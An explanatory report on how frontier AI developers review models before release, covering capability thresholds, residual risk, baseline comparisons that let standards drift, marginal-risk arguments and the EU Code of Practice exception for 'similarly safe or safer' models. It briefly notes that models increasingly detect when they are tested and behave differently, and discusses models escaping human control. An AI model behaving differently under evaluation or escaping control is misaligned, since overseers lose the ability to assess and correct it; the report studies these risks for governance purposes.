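# Whether per-model safety reviews of frontier AI systems converge on common standards

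## What is a per-model safety review, and what would count as convergence?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A per-model safety review is the developer's assessment of one such model before release, and it ends in a decision to release the model, release it with conditions, delay it or withhold it. Sometimes a government body or an outside firm takes part.

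Per-model safety reviews are a recent practice. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposed that developers write down in advance which abilities would count as dangerous and what they would do if they found them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nobody has set a common risk limit for all twelve. Each review decides about one model, and the next reviewer may follow that decision, depart from it or never learn the reasons for it.

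### The steps of one review

A review begins when a model is about to reach people or systems that could not use it before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, where models run in sealed computing environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment, where outsiders get access. A model must pass a safety review to move up a stage. Public attention goes mostly to external deployment, although the most advanced systems often run inside a company first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use.

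The reviewers then test what the model can do. They use benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), red-teaming (people or programs attack the model to find weaknesses) and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model's help than without it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how well the model automated acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. A good score proves that a model has an ability, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

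Most developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. Reviewers may also compare the model with an earlier one and assess its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline.

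A capability threshold is a proxy for risk. It describes what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try or what else would stop them. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with older industries, which set limits on the probability of harm. In US aviation, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable.

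If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). The risk that remains is called the residual risk. As an invented example, if a model without safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and safeguards removed nine-tenths of that chance, the residual risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year. In standard risk management, reviewers then reassess the risk and add safeguards until it is acceptable, or else stop the release. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should also include a safety margin to cover weak testing, safeguards that users get around, and abilities that grow after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' thresholds often lack one.

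The decision can take several forms between yes and no. A developer may release a model to a small group first, offer it only through an online service that it can monitor and switch off, or delay its release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said the delay could run longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

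The last part of a review is the published record, usually a system card, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A newer form in AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can list results without making such an argument. Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and later spread to other dangerous industries.

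Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Aerospace engineers build their argument from the start of design, based on the decisions that make the aircraft safe, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. Most published AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Safety cases are also hard to compare, because they come from a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the method open. Two sound cases may have little in common, and a reader would struggle to tell which developer had accepted more risk.

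### Who reviews, and who can stop a release

The developer always conducts the review and, in nearly every case, makes the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, then assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is similar. If a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team informs the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leadership makes the "go/no-go decision". At both companies, the people who make the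 final decision are also responsible for the business.

Government institutes test models but mostly cannot block them. The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Developers submit models voluntarily, under an executive order that expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November 2026 would generally allow deployment only if the developer carried out the National Security Agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

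So far, the law mostly holds developers to rules they write themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. OpenAI has responded to both with a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its existing policy to the new legal duties. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

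Outside auditors are the newest participants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their work as rigorously evaluating a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifying its safety claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says these firms can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Auditors have influence through what they find and publish, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

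### The level of a standard and its spread

Convergence means that reviewers treat similar models alike. People often also use the term to ask whether reviewers are getting stricter or looser, which is a separate question.

We can model each reviewer as having a limit, the highest residual risk at which it would still release a model. Because these risks range over many powers of ten, the geometric mean of the limits is a natural measure of the standard's level, and the ratio of the loosest limit to the strictest is a natural measure of the spread. Convergence means that this ratio shrinks over time.

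If developer A has a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year and developer B has a limit of 1 in 100,000, the level is 1 in 10,000 and the ratio is 100. The ratio falls to 1 whether B relaxes its limit to match A's or A tightens its limit to match B's, but the level becomes ten times looser in the first case and ten times stricter in the second. Convergence is complete either way, but the permitted risk is 100 times lower in the second case. The table shows the four combinations, again with invented limits.

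| Level | Spread | Limits of two reviewers (per year) | What their decisions on similar models would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Narrow | 1 in 1,000,000 for both | Both delay or restrict a model at the same low risk |
| Strict | Wide | 1 in 100,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | One releases models that the other holds back, though both refuse the most dangerous |
| Loose | Narrow | 1 in 1,000 for both | Both release with the same weak safeguards and seldom refuse |
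| Loose | Wide | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 | One sometimes refuses; the other releases almost anything |

Reviewers can agree on a low standard, so agreement alone doesn't show that their reviews are adequate. Wide variation between reviewers is also harmful, even when the average limit is strict. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose any on the market, so the most lenient reviewer determines much of the public's exposure to misuse.

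A reviewer's risk limit can't be observed directly, but its decisions put bounds on it. If a reviewer releases a model with a residual risk of 1 in 100,000, its limit is at least that high. If it holds back a model at 1 in 1,000, its limit is lower than that. Releases alone never supply the upper bound, so when every model is far below every reviewer's limit, all of them approve and a strict reviewer looks the same as a lax one. Good evidence of how much limits differ therefore comes from models close to the limits, and above all from delays, refusals and conditions. Evidence that the limits are converging needs such cases from at least two dates.

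### Agreement on procedure and agreement on risk

Reviewers can also agree on the steps without agreeing on how much risk to accept. METR found that all twelve policies included safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Fewer included the parts that constrain a developer most. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

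Agreement on risk is harder to find. In the March 2025 edition of the same survey, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, and no clear framework for deciding. Thresholds that sound alike can measure different things. OpenAI's measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's measures additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Developers also use thresholds for different purposes. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as "do not release", whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI a threshold triggers a set of safeguards, after which the model can be released. Developers have not settled how to combine risks either, so it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise fine.

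Readers can check agreement on procedure from policies and system cards. Checking agreement on accepted risk would require two models with similar test results and a record of which safeguards each developer thought sufficient. Two companies could run identical trials and fill in identical reports, yet accept residual risks that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Why public records hide the spread

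This comparison is rarely possible, mainly because each developer reviews its own models. When one company releases a model and another delays, an outsider cannot tell whether the second company is stricter or has a more dangerous model. Researchers in medicine or law can give the same case to several doctors or judges and compare their answers, but nobody does that routinely with frontier models. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, may be one of the few organizations able to make such a comparison.

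Developers also seldom state their limits precisely enough for others to apply them. Amodei explained Anthropic's delay by saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This shows that Anthropic has a limit and sometimes acts on it, but not what the limit is. Decisions not to release a model are the most informative, but they are also the least documented, because system cards normally accompany a release.

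Confidentiality removes further information from published reviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms of Apollo Research's four-month assessment. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its report. These terms are fairly generous, but two such reports would still have different gaps, making them harder to compare.

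Government records are no fuller in the United States. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* but still could not establish which models it covered. Outsiders have only indirect evidence: the wording of policies, the safeguards that developers name in system cards, and the dates of publicly known delays and the reasons given for them.

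## How can comparison with earlier models tighten or loosen a standard?

Reviewers can rarely measure a model's risk directly, so they often ask whether it is about as safe as an earlier model already in use, called the reference model. Over many reviews, the standard can tighten, loosen or stay the same, depending on which reference model the reviewers choose and how much extra risk they tolerate. In the invented examples that follow, the first approved model has a residual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year.

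### Drift from the last approved model

Suppose a reviewer approves any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last approved one. If the first model has a risk of 1 in 100,000, the second may have a risk of 1.1 in 100,000 and the third 1.21 in 100,000. After 12 such increases the permitted risk is 1.1^12, or about 3.1 times the starting level, and after 24 it is nearly ten times. This is downward drift, a gradual loosening of the standard through steps that each look small.

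These figures are upper limits. If developers used only half the tolerance each time, the risk would be 1.8 times its starting level after 12 approvals. But safeguards take money and time, so a developer racing its competitors has a reason to use the full tolerance. Test errors also tend to raise the risk, because a model is more likely to pass if the tests understate its risk.

The steps also get bigger, from 0.1 in 100,000 at the first approval to almost 0.29 at the twelfth. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute allowance of 0.1 in 100,000 per approval would still loosen the standard, but only to 2.2 times the starting level after 12 approvals. Comparing every new model with the first approved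 one would keep the standard from drifting past 1.1 times the starting level.

The newest model's risk is only part of the total. If all 13 models stay in use and their risks add up, the total after 12 approvals is about 24.5 in 100,000. Developers can retire models that run on their own servers, but not open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep the weights.

### Tightening from the safest approved model

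Suppose the reviewer approves a model only if it tests no worse than the safest model approved so far. This rule tightens the standard even if models never become safer, because test results contain noise.

If ten models with the same true risk go through review, and one standard deviation of test error is a factor of two, some results will fall well below the true risk by chance. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest of the ten results will typically be 2^1.54, or 2.9, times lower than the true risk. An eleventh identical model held to that result must look almost three times safer than it is. Its chance of scoring below all ten is 1 in 11, since each of the eleven results is equally likely to be the lowest.

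A standard ratchets upward when each decision can tighten it but not loosen it. Some of the tightening can be useful, because when one developer finds a better safeguard, the others have to match it. Tightening caused by noise in the test results makes nobody safer, and it rewards developers for testing repeatedly. A developer that ran the test ten times on the eleventh model and reported only the best result would pass half the time. The safest approved model may also be the least capable one, in which case the rule blocks capable models whatever their benefits.

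### A fixed limit

Reviewers can compare each model with a limit set in advance, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, rather than with a reference model. With the same test error, a model with twice the permitted risk would pass about 16% of the time, whether it was the first such model or the twelfth. Adding a safety margin by approving only models that test below half the limit would reduce that chance to about 2%.

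The table compares the rules, with the starting level set to 1. The row for the safest model assumes that all the models are equally risky and that test error is a factor of two.

| Rule | Permitted risk after 4 models | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the last approved model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| At most 10% above the first approved model | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No worse than the safest approved model | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
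| Fixed limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit on each model doesn't limit the risk from all models together. If twelve models each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the risks add, the total is about 12 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US space industry handled a similar problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator could in principle set one limit for all frontier models in this way, though it would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies.

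The bigger obstacle is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and a company can use the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions on those thresholds. They still see an advantage in writing the limit down early, because a company that decides what is acceptable after seeing the estimate has strong incentives to accept the estimated risk.

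The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, wrote in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a static historical standard is consistent but could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It said that comparison with the current state of the world adapts to change but can lead to "risk creep". The Forum did not choose between the two.

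### Two reviewers who follow only their own cases

Now suppose two reviewers each treat their own past decisions as precedent and ignore the other's. Each reviewer's standard shifts a little with every case, up or down at random, because the evidence is ambiguous and the staff change. If each shift has standard deviation s, the gap between the two standards after n cases each has standard deviation s√(2n), because the variances of independent shifts add. After eight cases each, that is 4s.

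If s corresponds to a factor of 1.25, then 4s corresponds to 1.25^4, or about 2.4. Two reviewers who started with the same standards and made no biased decisions could easily end up accepting risks that differ by a factor of two or more. The gap keeps widening, but more slowly, and reaches 8s after 32 steps.

Reading each other's decisions keeps reviewers much closer together. If they close a quarter of the gap between them at every step, the gap's standard deviation levels off at about 2.1s, however many cases they decide. But their shared standard can still drift. If both move equally towards each other, their average has a standard deviation of 2s after eight steps, the same as if they never read each other's decisions. Reviewers who follow each other can converge on a standard that nobody chose, so they also need a fixed reference point outside their own decisions.

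### Stronger safeguards and the same standard

A developer can strengthen its safeguards from one model to the next and still accept more risk, because models also become more dangerous. Suppose a model without safeguards has a risk of 10 in 100,000, and its safeguards block 90% of it, leaving 1 in 100,000. If the next model's unmitigated risk is four times as high, its safeguards must block 97.5% to keep the remaining risk the same. Safeguards that blocked 95% would look like an improvement in the system card, but the remaining risk would double. If the unmitigated risk quadrupled again, the safeguards would have to block about 99.4%.

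This calculation assumes that harm falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards block, which isn't true when attackers keep trying. If each attacker tries ten times and needs one success, safeguards that block 90% of attempts stop only 35% of attackers. To keep the residual risk constant after a fourfold increase in unmitigated risk, the safeguards would have to block about 98.2% of attempts. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a jailbreak that works once will often work again. To tell whether a developer's standard has tightened, an outsider therefore needs an estimate of the unmitigated risk as well as a list of safeguards.

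### What developers compare a model with

Frontier developers usually assess a model's marginal risk, which is generally easier to measure than its total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of baseline for marginal risk: human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and competitors' models.

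The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is approved. Suppose attackers always use the best available tool, and the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in 100,000 without AI. The chance is 12 in 100,000 if the best tool is the developer's last model, 15 if it is a rival's model, and 15.5 if it is the new model. The new model then adds 5.5 in 100,000 compared with a world without AI, 3.5 compared with the developer's last model, and 0.5 compared with the rival's. A reviewer who permits an increase of at most 1 in 100,000 would approve the new model only if the baseline is the rival's model.

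*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds a baseline without AI by breaking an attack into steps and estimating each from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline, because it could not happen without AI. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers it creates.

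Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, narrow the choice of baseline to a "pre-AI" one, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which one they used.

### The boiling frog

Alaga and Chen's main objection to post-AI baselines is that each model may look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the example above, if each of the next 20 releases raises the yearly risk by 0.5 in 100,000 over the best tool then available, the risk rises from 15 to 25 in 100,000. Every release passes, but the risk with the last model is 15 in 100,000 higher than it would be without AI, fifteen times the permitted increase.

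A proportional allowance is worse because the risk grows exponentially, as it did under the 10% rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same warning about using existing models as the baseline, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

Developers reply that they control only the risk they add. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, the increase in risk from lowering its own safeguards "would be small". OpenAI's April 2025 policy had a similar clause, which required OpenAI to conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This reasoning has some force, because if an attacker can use an unprotected model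 of equal ability, one developer's safeguards may prevent very little.

Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that the conditions hold. The developer would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, but developers struggle to measure even their own. Attackers would also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents depend on how many people use a model, so a second developer that lowers its safeguards exposes its own users as well. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

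In a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another answered that this need not hold, using an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is then 99.2%. Without one of them it is 96%, so each can truthfully claim to add about 3 percentage points, a thirtieth of the total. If each developer's chance is instead 1%, the total is about 3% and each adds a third of it. A developer's claim that it adds little risk is therefore most accurate when the others have already made catastrophe almost certain, and all three developers can make that claim at once.

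Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet courts in some jurisdictions hold all of them liable.

A developer also has some influence over its rivals' behaviour, because they react to what it does. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six developers' policies referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. If one of these companies weakens its safeguards, it changes the baseline for the others, and the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them. Koessler and colleagues add that counting models that rivals are *expected* to release could make every company reckless, partly because each assumes that the others will be.

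So the defence works best in a narrow case, where the risk is misuse, a rival's model is demonstrably available and less protected, and attackers can easily switch to it. It doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report its results against both kinds of baseline, so that readers can see when a small addition brings the risk to a large total.

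### A European transport rule

Comparison with existing systems doesn't have to loosen a standard. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Engineers can accept more of one risk if they reduce others by at least as much. If an existing metro line has 3 deaths from collisions and 5 from falls per unit of travel, a new line with 1 and 6 would pass, since its total is 7 rather than 8.

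GAMAB has no 10% tolerance, so it doesn't permit the risk to grow step by step. But GAMAB still depends on good measurement. With test errors of a factor of two for both the old and the new system, a new system that was 25% riskier would seem at least as safe about 41% of the time. Railways can use their long accident records to reduce such errors, but frontier models have almost no accident records.

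The comparison is also easier for trains because a new train does much the same job as an old one, whereas a new frontier model can usually do more than its predecessor, including more harm. Applied to AI, GAMAB would require safeguards to improve at least as fast as dangerous abilities grow, as in the step from 90% to 97.5%. The reference system would also have to be one that met an accepted standard, not just any product on the market. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find similar reasoning in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

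### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Some proposals use comparison to decide how thoroughly to review a model, but base the decision itself on other criteria. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) do this for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models. An open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model level with them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation.

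Comparing a new model with earlier ones saves effort when the release probably changes little, but the standard shifts as the earlier models improve. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability this year and 80 next year. An open-weight model that scores 60 would get standardised tests now and perhaps only a simplified evaluation next year, although it could help an attacker just as much. The simplified evaluation is reasonable only if attackers can already get that ability elsewhere. A closed model's score doesn't prove that they can, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users.

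The measured gap between models also depends on the test and the models compared. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A reviewer could conclude that the release added little to what was already available, or that three open-weight models had nearly matched a frontier model in a dangerous ability.

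*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar moving scale for AI deployments in general. It scores a deployment as C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the system's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system yet observed, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. The score determines which safety buffers the developer needs. If the highest observed autonomy and the widest reach both double, an unchanged deployment's score falls to a quarter of its previous value. The paper presents this re-anchoring as an advantage, and it would be one if the aim were to find the deployments that matter most at a given time. But if the score were used to measure acceptable risk, the standard would loosen automatically as the leading systems advanced.

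Tse and colleagues partly guard against this. Their framework contains "red lines", unacceptable outcomes that don't depend on the frontier, and it suspends the release of any model that crosses one. It also treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because users can remove its safeguards. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that small increases over successive releases can add up, and they ask developers to check periodically whether the release threshold should change.

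The red lines help only if the simplified evaluation is good enough to detect a crossing. Mistakes are also harder to correct with open-weight models than with closed ones, which a developer can patch or withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month and that OpenAI could not reverse its release. If a later review found that an open-weight model had crossed a red line, the developer could tighten the standard for its next model, but other developers could still use the old model as a baseline.

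## What happens when resemblance to an approved product shortens the review?

The European Union lets a developer skip parts of a safety review if a new model closely resembles one that has already passed. The United States has regulated most medical devices on a similar principle since 1976, and researchers have traced the results over many generations of products. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models, so the device record is the best available guide to how the European rule might work.

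### The European rule

The rule is in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it. The chapter covers the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Before releasing one, a developer must complete a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable.

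In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explained the purpose of the exception using Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In this example, a company that trains all three at once and shows that Opus is safe has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku, provided that it gives them similar safeguards. Most of the effort then goes into the most dangerous model.

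The earlier model, which the Code calls a "safe reference model", must meet three conditions:

- The developer has put it through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 qualifies without any of this.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for another company's model if the developer has everything it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights.
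- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
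- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

Developers make this comparison separately for each risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore get the shorter review for biological weapons and the full review for cyberattacks.

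### What the developer may skip

| Duty | Most models | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Qualified outside evaluators test the model as well as the developer | No outside testing for the risks on which it matches the reference |
| Access after release | Outside evaluators get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | No such access for those risks |
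| Regular reports | The AI Office gets an update every six months on the developer's most capable models | No regular update if the model matches on every risk |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary of its report where that helps to assess or reduce the risks | No summary |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a justification for using the exception, and update its report if something seriously undermines its case for safety.

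Outside testing is probably the most important duty that a shortened review removes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that better access for outside evaluators reduces both undetected dangerous abilities and false alarms. Suppose a developer's own tests and independent outside tests would each miss a new dangerous ability 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time, so waiving the outside tests makes a miss five times as likely. In practice the benefit is smaller, because evaluators often use similar methods and make the same mistakes. The loss also matters less if outsiders recently tested the reference model thoroughly and little has changed since.

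However, the same paper notes that outside access could strain a developer's staff, and a team that supports evaluators for a small model has less time to support them for the flagship.

The Code contains another exemption based on comparison with an existing model, and it has fewer conditions. A developer need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding weights when a thief could download a more capable model. But the exemption requires no evidence that the downloadable model is safe, and it covers more models each time the best downloadable model improves.

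### A chain of three models

Suppose a developer releases model A in January after a full assessment, including outside tests. A scores 60 out of 100 on a benchmark of hacking skill. In March the developer finishes model B, which scores 61. The developer considers the one-point difference negligible, finds no other relevant change, and releases B without outside testing of its cyberattack capabilities. In June it finishes model C, which scores 62.

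Whether C needs the full review depends on whether B can serve as a reference model. C differs from A by two points, which requires the full review, but from B by only one, which qualifies it for the shorter review. If the developer compares C with B, outsiders will have tested neither B nor C, and after ten such steps the latest model could score 70.

The Code's wording doesn't clearly settle whether B can be a reference model. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it predates the Code. If a reference model loses its status, the developer must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" assessment for the models that relied on it. This implies that B hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't be a reference. But the Code also requires a full assessment before the release of any model with systemic risk, and exempts similarly safe models only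 from particular duties within it. A developer could therefore argue that B completed the full assessment by completing everything the Code required of it.

The stricter reading seems better because it means every model that takes the shorter review is compared directly with a model that had the full review or that predates the Code. Otherwise, a developer could use the exception to justify a long chain of shorter reviews with a single outside evaluation, which would defeat the purpose of requiring a reference model to pass the full review. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

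Suppose that in October criminals use A to break into hospital networks, and the developer concludes that A's cyber risk was never acceptable. A can then no longer serve as a reference model, and the developer has six months to find another reference that B matches or to complete everything it skipped for B. If B's own risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must take steps such as restricting B, withdrawing it or strengthening its safeguards, without waiting for the six months to end.

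The remedy is slower if B can serve as a reference for C. A developer might treat B as valid until B's six months end and only then start C's six months, so that outsiders first tested C a year after the break-ins. A careful developer would question B and C as soon as A failed, because a fault in A is a reasonable ground for doubting models that resemble it. Elsewhere, the Code supports this approach by counting reference models and the models matched to them as "similar models" and giving a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a model's report.

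### How close is close enough?

The benchmark condition requires that the new model score no higher than the reference on any relevant test. Test scores vary by chance, so a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference will score higher about half the time on each test. If the developer uses five benchmarks with independent errors, an equally capable model would score no higher on all five only about 3% of the time. In practice, the margin of error therefore determines which models pass.

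An identical model would pass about 42% of the time if the margin were one standard deviation of the difference between two scores, and about 89% of the time if it were two. But with the wider margin, a model that was truly one standard deviation more capable on every benchmark would pass 42% of the time. A developer could also run more test questions, which would reduce chance variation and allow a narrower margin in points.

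The Code calls the permitted margin "negligible" but gives no number. It also tells developers to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. A strict reading would require the new model to score clearly below the reference. A smaller sibling such as Haiku could easily do so, but an updated version of the same model usually couldn't. The safety margin requirement therefore fits the case Campos described, and a developer that used the exception for a series of upgrades would have to interpret that requirement loosely.

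A benchmark also stops being informative when the reference model gets nearly everything right. If the reference scores 98 out of 100, a far more capable successor can score at most two points higher, which may look negligible. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" benchmarks, which should mean replacing a test once leading models approach a perfect score. It also requires the developer to consider known differences in ability that the benchmarks miss, but this depends on the developer's judgement.

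### Has any developer used the exception?

No developer seems to have announced that it relied on the exception. The European Commission lists twenty-one signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Not all signatories make models advanced enough for that chapter to apply. METR (2025) included a section called "Similarly safe or safer models" in a template safety framework for developers, so at least one organisation expected companies to need the exception.

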